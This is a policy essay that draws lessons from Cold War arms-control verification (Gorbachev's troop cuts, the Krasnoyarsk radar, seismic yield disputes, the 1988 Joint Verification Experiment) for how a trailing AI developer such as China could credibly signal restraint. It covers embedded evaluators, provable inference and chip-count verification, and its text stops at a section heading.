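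The announcement surprised American intelligence. An estimate two weeks earlier had predicted that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO, and that any "unilateral reduction" would be a reorganization to make its units fight better. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) also includes testimony that Doug MacEachin, the head of Soviet analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was giving to senators as Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that if, a week earlier, his office had forecast a cut of 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy". It had struggled to get a hearing for a forecast of 50,000 to 60,000.

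Gorbachev took a risk at home. He told the party leadership about the cuts without giving the numbers, and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to expect opposition from the military. Even a sincere proposer can have things it badly wants to hide. Gorbachev refused to publish Soviet military spending, which he said was more than twice America's. He said that "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell" if people learned the figure.

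George H. W. Bush, the president-elect, met Gorbachev that same day and said he would need a little time to review the issues. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later dismissed the speech as "largely rhetorical flourish" and opposed an early summit because he thought good feelings might weaken the West. The two leaders didn't meet again for a year. Chernyaev called 1989 "the lost year", and Savranskaya and Blanton think Bush's delay deprived both countries of a year of possible disarmament.

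Other skeptics questioned the numbers. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation pointed out that the Soviet Union had about 5.1 million people under arms and a shrinking pool of recruits, so it might have had to cut anyway. The foundation also asked whether the men who left would be combat troops or construction workers. That was a fair question, and American intelligence set out to answer it in 1989.

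The agencies first agreed on what to look for. In April the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989) reported that analysts disagreed about whether Gorbachev's policy was largely tactical or a lasting change. It listed three signs that both sides could watch for over the next two to three years: real liberalization in Eastern Europe, completion of the promised cuts, and a substantial switch of arms factories to civilian production.

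By October the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) had concluded that "the Soviet withdrawal is real". About halfway through the withdrawal period, the Soviets had removed up to 2,800 tanks from Eastern Europe, roughly half the number they had promised. The council expected the cuts to reduce Soviet offensive power there significantly. But the Soviets had no formal obligation to continue, and they were adding artillery to the divisions that stayed.

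Soviet officials had also created a needless problem by promising too much. After the speech, they said they would destroy all the tanks leaving Eastern Europe, then that they would turn some into bulldozers, and then that they might keep them. The tanks mostly went to units and bases inside the Soviet Union, where they replaced older ones. The council observed that this made military sense and was about what it would have expected without the extra statements.

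### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each superpower to build large early-warning radars only on its borders, facing outward. The Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. For years it told the Americans that the radar was for tracking satellites. But in an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty.

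Moscow tried several ways of settling the matter without admitting this. In 1987 it let American congressmen visit the radar, but a State Department spokesman suggested the tour might be a propaganda ploy and said only dismantling the radar would resolve the issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that in 1988 Washington declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar came down. The Soviets also offered to dismantle it if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for some years.

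In September 1989 Gorbachev finally promised Bush that he would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar station without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the ABM Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quoted a senior State Department official as saying that the more candid the Soviets were about such things, "the greater the degree of confidence".

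The radar had never operated, so giving it up did the Soviets little military harm and mainly embarrassed them. Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, which is a little hard to accept given Katayev's note. Still, the admission confirmed that the Americans who had examined the evidence were right. The demolition, which began in the spring of 1990, was easy to check because the building was 30 stories tall.

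| Step | Cost to the Soviet Union | Ease of reversal | Visibility to outsiders | Western judgment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite moratorium, 1983 | Low; development continued | Easy | High for launches, low for development | Administration dismissed it; Congress restricted US tests |
| Nuclear-test moratorium, 1985–87 | Moderate, rising with each extension | Easy | High except for small tests | Administration refused to join and saw an appeal to its critics |
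| Abolition plan, 1986 | Almost none | Easy | Nothing to observe | Reagan welcomed it; Weinberger saw propaganda; Thatcher thought it dangerous |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High: over twice as many missiles as the US | Hard once the missiles were gone | High, with inspectors | Reagan and Shultz began to change their minds; the agencies did not |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | High, including opposition at home | Possible, but slow | High for withdrawals, lower for what became of the tanks | Bush waited; the agencies confirmed the withdrawal in 1989 |
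| Krasnoyarsk admission, 1989 | Embarrassment and a wasted radar | Hard after demolition | High | US official called it encouraging |

### Why minds changed

Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance fits much of this history. The steps of 1983 to 1986, which sacrificed little, changed few minds inside the administration, while the INF Treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan changed the two that mattered most. But sacrifice alone can't explain why people who saw the same actions reacted differently. Yarhi-Milo finds only moderate support for the theory, because Weinberger did not change his mind at all and the agencies rarely used such actions to judge Soviet aims. They looked instead at Soviet forces, which they overestimated, and went on inferring hostile intentions because those forces were still modernizing. In an estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall in November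 1989, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Another explanation is personal contact. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, has argued that leaders can build trust by meeting face to face. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988 and came to regard him as a friend. Small favors also impressed him. In 1987 some people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive permission to leave the Soviet Union. This required very little of Moscow, but Reagan counted it among the "real deeds" he was seeing.

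But contact can also mislead. Another of Yarhi-Milo's cases is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he was a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan still thought Soviet goals were unchanged after his first summit with Gorbachev in November 1985. Their meetings probably made Reagan readier to notice when Gorbachev later took steps that required sacrifice, but a liar could have used the meetings in the same way.

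Soviet economic decline explains why Gorbachev made his offers better than it explains why anyone believed them. American analysts knew about the decline and for years treated it as a reason for doubt, since a government that only wanted a rest from the arms race would also offer cuts. Some still feared in 1989 that Moscow would become combative again once its economy recovered. The decline also can't easily explain the form of the concessions. A government that only wanted a rest could have asked for equal cuts, as Russia asked for an equal freeze in 1898, instead of destroying more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

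Podvig's documents are evidence against crediting pressure from Reagan, above all SDI, as many Americans do. The first large Soviet response to SDI, in July 1985, was to expand the country's own space weapons and missile defenses, and the dispute over SDI wrecked the Reykjavik summit. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Gorbachev and his advisers have also denied being overawed by American might, though they would hardly say otherwise. The American missiles that began arriving in Europe in 1983 seem a more plausible source of pressure, because they gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a treaty that removed both sides' missiles.

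On balance, Soviet decline and perhaps pressure explain why Gorbachev wanted restraint. Actions that required sacrifice seem to have done most to persuade Reagan and Shultz, with personal contact helping them see those actions as sincere.

### What the Soviet Union had to give up

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in wealth and technology, but it led in the missiles and troops that it cut. That lead made its concessions unusually convincing, because each one removed part of a threat. It also gave the Soviet Union room to cut, since even after the 1988 cuts it would have had more than twice as many people under arms as the United States.

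A trailing AI developer may have nothing comparable to give up. If China has a seventh of America's compute and gives up a tenth of its own, the United States is hardly any safer, and China has lost something it can't spare. China's clearest strengths are its open-weight models and its electricity supply, and it's uncertain whether American officials fear either as NATO feared Soviet tanks.

Gorbachev also had time to be believed, since he could take about three years to convince Reagan and four to convince the intelligence agencies. China may be six to nine months behind in AI models, so if a leader took three or four years to decide whether to believe an offer, both sides would long since have replaced the systems it covered.

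### First steps for a trailing AI developer

The Soviet record suggests some tests for a first step. The best Soviet steps met specific American demands, as the INF terms, the exit permits and the radar did. A useful step also removes something the leader fears or an opportunist would need. The leader should be able to verify the step and respond to a reversal before the laggard can complete it. The laggard must be able to withstand the consequences even if the leader does nothing for a year, as Bush did. Its officials should also promise exactly what they intend to do, so that they don't have to explain discrepancies later, as happened with the Soviet tanks.

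A pause in training large models would do poorly on most of these tests. Like the nuclear-test moratorium, it could end without warning, and it would be harder for outsiders to observe.

Ending the distillation of American models looks more promising. American officials have publicly complained about it, so Beijing would be meeting a known demand. Stopping would also hurt an opportunist more than a sincere proposer, because anyone who hopes to catch up during a halt needs to copy. American companies could look for violations in their own traffic, but a careful copier can hide behind many accounts, and China could resume at any time. Beijing would probably also have to admit to the copying, which would be embarrassing, but the Krasnoyarsk case suggests that an admission may itself raise confidence.

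China could also withhold the files of its most capable open-weight models. It leads in open-weight models, and anyone can see whether a company has published one. The policy would be easy to reverse, but a model held back for six months loses much of its value, so the developer couldn't recover everything it gave up by waiting. However, a company may also close its models to make more money, so withholding them wouldn't clearly show restraint. Beijing could reduce that doubt by publishing the level of dangerous capability above which it would withhold a model, and by applying that threshold to every Chinese company.

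The nearest equivalent to withdrawing tank divisions would be to delay a large data center already under construction. Satellites could show whether work had stopped, and restarting would take months. An opportunist would hate to delay because it needs the chips to catch up. A delay might also set a sincere laggard back too far, so it would do better to delay one site for a fixed period than to give up its building program. It would also have to refrain from quietly installing that site's chips elsewhere.

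## Offering inspection: what the seismic disputes teach

Inspection seems to be the best evidence a laggard can offer, but inspectors who can see that a country has no forbidden weapons can often also see how few permitted ones it has. A weak country may be relying on its rivals to overestimate it, so it can lose more than a strong one by admitting inspectors. If it refuses, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is hiding a violation or weakness.

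### Khrushchev and Open Skies

Eisenhower presented his Open Skies proposal at Geneva on July 21, 1955. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints, and each would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said his government would study the idea. At the buffet afterward, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin and thought the plan was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

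The U.S. State Department's record of that conversation, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), calls the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev objected that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had.

Soviet forces were smaller than Khrushchev implied, and aerial photographs would have helped to show it. He didn't give that as his reason for refusing, and neither American record proves that it was, but his later remark that test-ban inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness makes it plausible. He would have had reason to refuse even if his forces had been stronger, because an enemy could also use photographs of airfields to target them. The exchange was also unequal, since Soviet officials could learn a good deal about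 the United States from its newspapers, while the Americans had few other ways to see inside the Soviet Union.

### Enough to verify, too much to reveal

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains most failures of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they argue that an agreement's monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. They call the conflict between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

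A simplified version of their model shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. Let *q* be the chance that a secret attempt to arm comes to light, *R* what the cheat would then forfeit, and *B* what the attempt is worth to it. Monitoring deters cheating if

*qR* ≥ *B*

So *q* must be at least *B*/*R*. If cheating is worth 2 and the cheat would forfeit 5, the inspectors need a 40% chance of finding out. But the more they see, the more they learn that would be useful in a war or an arms race. At some point the inspected state does better by expelling them and arming. If it reaches that point when *q* is only 25%, no inspection scheme can work, even though both sides would be better off with an agreement that both kept. (The numbers are invented.)

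Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three large arms competitions. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that accepting such low stocks was "entirely dependent upon the facts remaining unknown to other countries". Britain even worried that its ally France might learn of the shortage and conclude that the British guarantee against German attack was worthless.

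Iraq's case had worse consequences. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq most often obstructed inspectors at President Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his security. That office had also hidden Iraq's weapons programs, so inspectors needed access to it. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq was mainly protecting its leader, and the doubts raised by its obstruction contributed to the 2003 war.

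States can sometimes escape the trade-off by limiting things that outsiders can count without help. Governments limited battleships between the wars because spies and journalists could see them under construction, and later limited missile launchers because satellites could see them. Negotiators can also narrow the inspections, as they did for the INF Treaty after American officials realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections.

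Open Skies fits only part of the theory. Khrushchev objected to what the flights would reveal, but the proposal also came with no limit on arms. The Soviet Union would have exposed its forces without American restraint in return, so we can't infer from the case whether it would have accepted overflights as part of a treaty. Moscow's offer of control posts that May suggests it did not oppose all foreign observers.

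The theory also seems to account poorly for leaders that don't want a deal, as the United States apparently didn't in 1955. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government set on superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, because that is cheaper. But their answer assumes the laggard would agree to stay behind.

### A legal test that looked illegal

In a different dispute, in the 1970s and 1980s, the leader had too little information and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not consent to ratification, but both governments said they would observe the limit. Neither had inspectors at the other's test site, so the Americans judged the size of Soviet explosions mainly from seismic waves recorded more than 2,000 kilometers away.

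To calculate an explosion's magnitude, seismologists usually measured the P wave, which travels through the Earth's interior and arrives first. They divided the wave's height on the recording by its period, took the logarithm, and added a correction for distance. Each additional unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as large.

To convert magnitude into explosive yield, they needed explosions whose yields they already knew. Those were mostly American tests in Nevada. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give commonly used formulas for both countries' main test sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

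Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, which the treaty allowed, therefore has a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.08

An analyst who reads that magnitude on the Nevada curve gets

log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, or about 470 kilotons

So a perfectly legal test looks more than three times the limit.

The difference comes from the rock deep below the two sites. The western United States is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits P waves well. Surface waves largely bypass the hot zone, so seismologists could use them as a check. When explosions at the two sites produced equal surface waves, the P waves from Kazakhstan were about twice as large.

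American officials knew about the problem and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but they disagreed about how large it should be. The disagreement mattered because, under the formulas, each tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimated yield by about a third.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 kilotons |
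| 0.20 | About 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | About 170 kilotons |
| 0.40 | About 150 kilotons |

These figures are a reconstruction, because the formula for Kazakhstan dates from 1992, after the dispute had ended, and the constants the American government used at the time were secret. But officials probably overestimated Soviet yields for years. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, records that panels of seismologists had repeatedly recommended a larger correction over the previous decade, and that the government had increased it several times.

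### The charge of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. The main evidence was that several Soviet tests had larger seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed.

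The first observation depends on the correction. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues subtracted 0.35 from the magnitudes of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Their estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including the available surface-wave data changed the average to 150. The two averages are not independent, because the team had chosen 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves. Still, the surface waves were good evidence, since the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects them.

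The growth in Soviet tests had innocent explanations too. The Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site, to Kazakhstan, and a similar pattern had appeared in the two years before the treaty.

Even with the right correction, some legal tests will seem too big. If a country explodes many devices at exactly 150 kilotons, measurement error will put about half of the estimates above the limit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, and the same method gave a similar number for American tests. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with the treaty. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favor Moscow, did many of these studies.

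In August 1987 Evernden and Marsh explained in *Physics Today* how the test sites differed, so any interested official could read about it. But the quarrel continued, partly because the treaty required each country to provide geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area only after ratification. The Senate was reluctant to ratify a treaty that it thought the United States couldn't verify, and the United States couldn't get the data that would have improved verification until the Senate ratified it.

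### American instruments near Semipalatinsk

A private group gained access to the Soviet Union for seismic monitoring before the American government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Soviet test site and three near the one in Nevada. Soviet and American scientists would operate the stations jointly.

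The Americans set up the first station on July 9, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that it was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. Gorbachev's moratorium was still in force, so there were no nuclear explosions to record. Jonathan Berger, one of the American scientists, was nevertheless "very pleased" with the data, according to *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (Los Angeles Times).

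In September 1987, the two teams set off three chemical explosions of about 10 to 20 tons. Stations between 200 and 650 kilometers away clearly recorded the seismic waves, including high-frequency ones. This was useful for a future ban on small tests, because high frequencies make it harder to muffle an explosion in a cavity. Seismologists still disagreed about how far results from one region applied to the whole Soviet Union.

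The project showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners with instruments work close to one of its most secret sites, and that they could start within weeks. It also weakened the argument that Soviet secrecy made a test ban impossible to check. But it could not settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. To do that, the Americans had to measure a large nuclear explosion whose yield they could establish independently, and the stations recorded only seismic waves. The project also did not persuade the Reagan administration to stop testing.

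Data from the stations couldn't resolve every question about the moratorium either. On August 1, 1986, a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare, raised suspicions that the Soviets had broken their moratorium. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that recordings from the region were inconclusive, and that data from distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. An inspected party can't assume that data from nearby instruments will be enough to disprove every accusation.

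### A cable beside the bomb

The two governments agreed in December 1987 to measure explosions at each other's test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one of the other's nuclear tests from close by.

In the American method, called CORRTEX, technicians drilled a second hole about ten meters from the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable and shorted it out from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface recorded how quickly the cable got shorter, which showed how fast the shock wave was expanding. A bigger explosion produces a faster wave, so scientists could work out the yield if they knew the properties of the rock.

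For large explosions, CORRTEX has an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, so a reading of 150 kilotons means that the true yield is very likely between 115 and 195. The American government usually gave its seismic estimates an uncertainty factor of two, which would make the range 75 to 300. More importantly, seismologists could record the same explosion from a distance and compare its magnitude with the yield measured by the cable. They could then estimate the yields of other tests in the same kind of rock without anyone at the site.

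Calibration also applies to past tests, so the Soviet offer was informative even before any calibration took place. Western seismologists already had recordings of the earlier Soviet tests, and if those tests had been far above 150 kilotons, a good calibration would have exposed them all. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions the argument that a Soviet government which had cheated would never have made such an offer. Accepting calibration carried great risk for a government that had cheated and little for one that hadn't, so the offer is close to an ideal credible signal. It isn't quite conclusive, because a calibration may be valid only near the explosion, and a cheat might have chosen a spot with unusual geology.

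The experiment also gave away fairly little. Foreigners had to visit the test site, but the cable measured only a shock wave in rock. Analyzing the radioactive debris, another way to establish yield, might have revealed details of the bomb's design. The Soviets also got to make the same kind of measurement in Nevada.

After the experiment, the two governments negotiated a new protocol with better verification, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Better relations deserve some of the credit. The foreign ministers had agreed to the experiment in the same week that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by political change within a country, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's arrival fits that idea. But American officials still needed a way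 to measure the size of Soviet explosions, which better relations alone couldn't provide.

The experiment didn't reduce nuclear testing, as the limit stayed at 150 kilotons. CORRTEX also couldn't find a secret test, because someone has to know where the bomb is to lower a cable next to it.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the opposite danger. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and still had its nuclear arsenal, so American leaders probably thought they were risking little.

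The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it from outside. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992.

The Soviet government was probably keeping its promise in the yield dispute, but it appeared to be cheating. It was also violating the biological weapons treaty on a vast scale, and was able to deny this for years. Both problems came partly from the lack of inspection. American officials who had learned to distrust Soviet promises were right about biological weapons and probably wrong about yields, and their general distrust didn't help them tell the two cases apart.

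Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet program, however. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine and to grow a germ for a weapon, so inspectors have nothing as simple as an explosive yield to measure. The leader may also refuse to be inspected. In 1991, when the Soviet program was no longer a secret, the United States opposed routine inspections under the convention, mainly to protect its own biodefense research.

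### What made an offer persuasive

The 1988 experiment persuaded people largely because it measured the quantity in dispute. The Americans said Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, and the cable measured the size of one. Open Skies would have revealed far more about the Soviet Union, but it didn't address a particular accusation. The NRDC stations produced excellent data that were more useful for a test ban than for the argument over 150 kilotons. A narrow offer is also safer for a laggard with weaknesses to hide, but it still has to address the point in dispute.

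Letting the other side take its own measurement is much more convincing than giving it a number. In 1960 Soviet negotiators reported that a chemical explosion of 660 tons had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test would in Nevada. Albert Latter, the scientist who had proposed muffling explosions in caverns, refused to accept this because the Soviets had given no "confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues point out that the Soviet report makes sense now that seismologists understand the difference between the two sites. If the Soviets had invited Latter to bring his own seismometer, both governments might have learned about that difference decades earlier. The 1974 treaty had a similar weakness because each country was to announce the yields of its own calibration explosions, and many experts saw little value in figures that nobody else could check.

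Joint work helps because each side can trust its own instruments and watch how the other uses them. It also makes the exchange look less like an admission of guilt. In 1988 the United States had to open its test site as well, so the Soviets were not singled out as suspects.

The evidence that an offer should come early is weaker, since the most successful one came 14 years after the treaty was signed. But if the two governments had calibrated their sites in the 1970s, American officials would have had much less reason to accuse Moscow of cheating, and Soviet officials would have had less reason to think the accusations were a pretext. An early offer is also better evidence of good faith, because a party that waits until it has been accused may only be giving in to pressure.

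*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is one of the papers that now cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent for AI. The main difficulty will be finding something in AI as measurable as the yield of a bomb. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), starts from the same problem, asking how broad goals for AI can become "concrete, checkable claims".

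## What a trailing AI developer can open to checking

A trailing developer first has to pick a claim that outsiders can test. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, suggests three in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The developer could claim that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones, that the model on those chips passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

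Shih and colleagues group the ways of checking such claims into three approaches. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to the developer, proof-based verification on computed evidence that the developer can't easily fake, and infrastructure-based verification on monitoring the chips and data centers. Some of these methods would work today, while others exist only as prototypes.

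### Outside evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, an outside team with ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month.

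Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. METR published the first results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even deep access may not settle a dispute.

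OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Altman had promised. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce says this isn't comparable to "employee-like" access.

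Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. However, MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. One researcher told MPR News that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

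A trailing developer should avoid this kind of gap between what it promises and what it delivers, which also hurt Soviet officials when they changed their story about the tanks. It could start from the terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Those terms give evaluators full editorial control and rule out other significant business with the company and payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators also disclose what access they had.

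Embedded evaluators could confirm that a known laboratory had stopped its largest training run, but not that the government had no other laboratory. Letting them in would expose the laboratory's methods, but a trailing developer probably has less to lose from this than Anthropic does, because its methods are less useful to the developers ahead of it.

For China, the harder problem is finding evaluators both governments would accept. Washington would probably discount a purely Chinese team's findings, and Beijing might suspect an American team of spying. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", so American experts have no obvious counterpart. A mixed team, like the one that ran the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, seems most promising.

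China could also protect employees who report violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists such protection as a way for employees to confirm or contradict what their employers say, and warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight. Beijing would give up little by passing a law to protect these employees, but they might not trust it.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

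A developer can sometimes prove facts about its model's files without letting outsiders read them. It first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short string computed from the files that would change if the files did. When the model answers a question, the developer attaches a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted model produced the answer. Other people can check the proof without seeing the model.

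Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype the company built for provable inference. Anthropic thinks proofs of inference could help check whether developers obey limits on the pace of AI. For example, a developer that promised not to use its newest model for automated AI research could prove which model its researchers were using, at least on the computers it had declared.

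Proving an answer with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If a developer proved one answer in a hundred, the computing it uses for answers would rise by roughly 70% to 95%, which a trailing developer short of chips could hardly spare. FlashProve also covers only a model's answers. With a similar overhead, no developer would have enough computing to prove a whole frontier training run.

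An inspector can check training with less computing power by repeating only small parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between, and publishes fingerprints of these records. Later the inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the saved copy, and sees whether the result matches the next copy closely enough. If the developer had used different data from what it recorded, the results would probably not match.

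The computers that repeat the work need the developer's code and data, so both sides have to trust that the facility won't leak them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". Engineers have only begun to test the equipment. Amodo reported in August 2026 that it was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with devices that tap the network traffic. The startup Lucid Computing was running racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes its negative findings too. Amodo has an interest in making the technology look promising, and these tests involve only a few racks, while a data center can hold tens of thousands of chips.

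A trailing developer can start publishing fingerprints of its records now, even if no inspector opens the records for years. If it later changes the records, they will no longer match the fingerprints. The sealed records could later expose past cheating, as old seismic recordings could have done in the dispute over Soviet tests. The developer could still hide a run by leaving it out of the records.

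The idea has some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's data or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is true for some claims, but FlashProve's price suggests that developers won't be able to do it routinely for a while.

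### Counting chips and limiting their connections

Governments could start counting chips much sooner. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately if a country let them into its data centers. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would be a good place to begin, because a count there would replace analysts' rough estimate from satellite images. Comparing the two would also show how accurate the analysts' method is, so they could improve their estimates for every other Chinese data center. The Chinese government would have to decide whether it wanted analysts to have those better estimates.

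A chip count shows how much computing a site could do, but not what it is doing. Power meters help a little because they show when chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced government were trying to disguise the training.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running a model to answer questions in text send out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a narrow one to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

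An H100 running at half its rated speed can do about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A group of 128 would need almost 50 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the narrow connections would effectively rule out a run of that size. But the same group could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six months. Enforcing the 10²⁴ limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would therefore take smaller groups or closer monitoring.

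Limiting the connections also signals sincerity fairly well, because it sets back an opportunist more than a sincere laggard, which can still serve customers with the same chips. The laggard could restore the connections later, but inspectors on site would notice.

More precise methods are further off. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that would each sit beside an AI chip, record or restrict the chip's work, and destroy the chip if someone tampered with the processor. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They warned that the vast majority of the methods in their report would need years of research first.

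### Checking a sample

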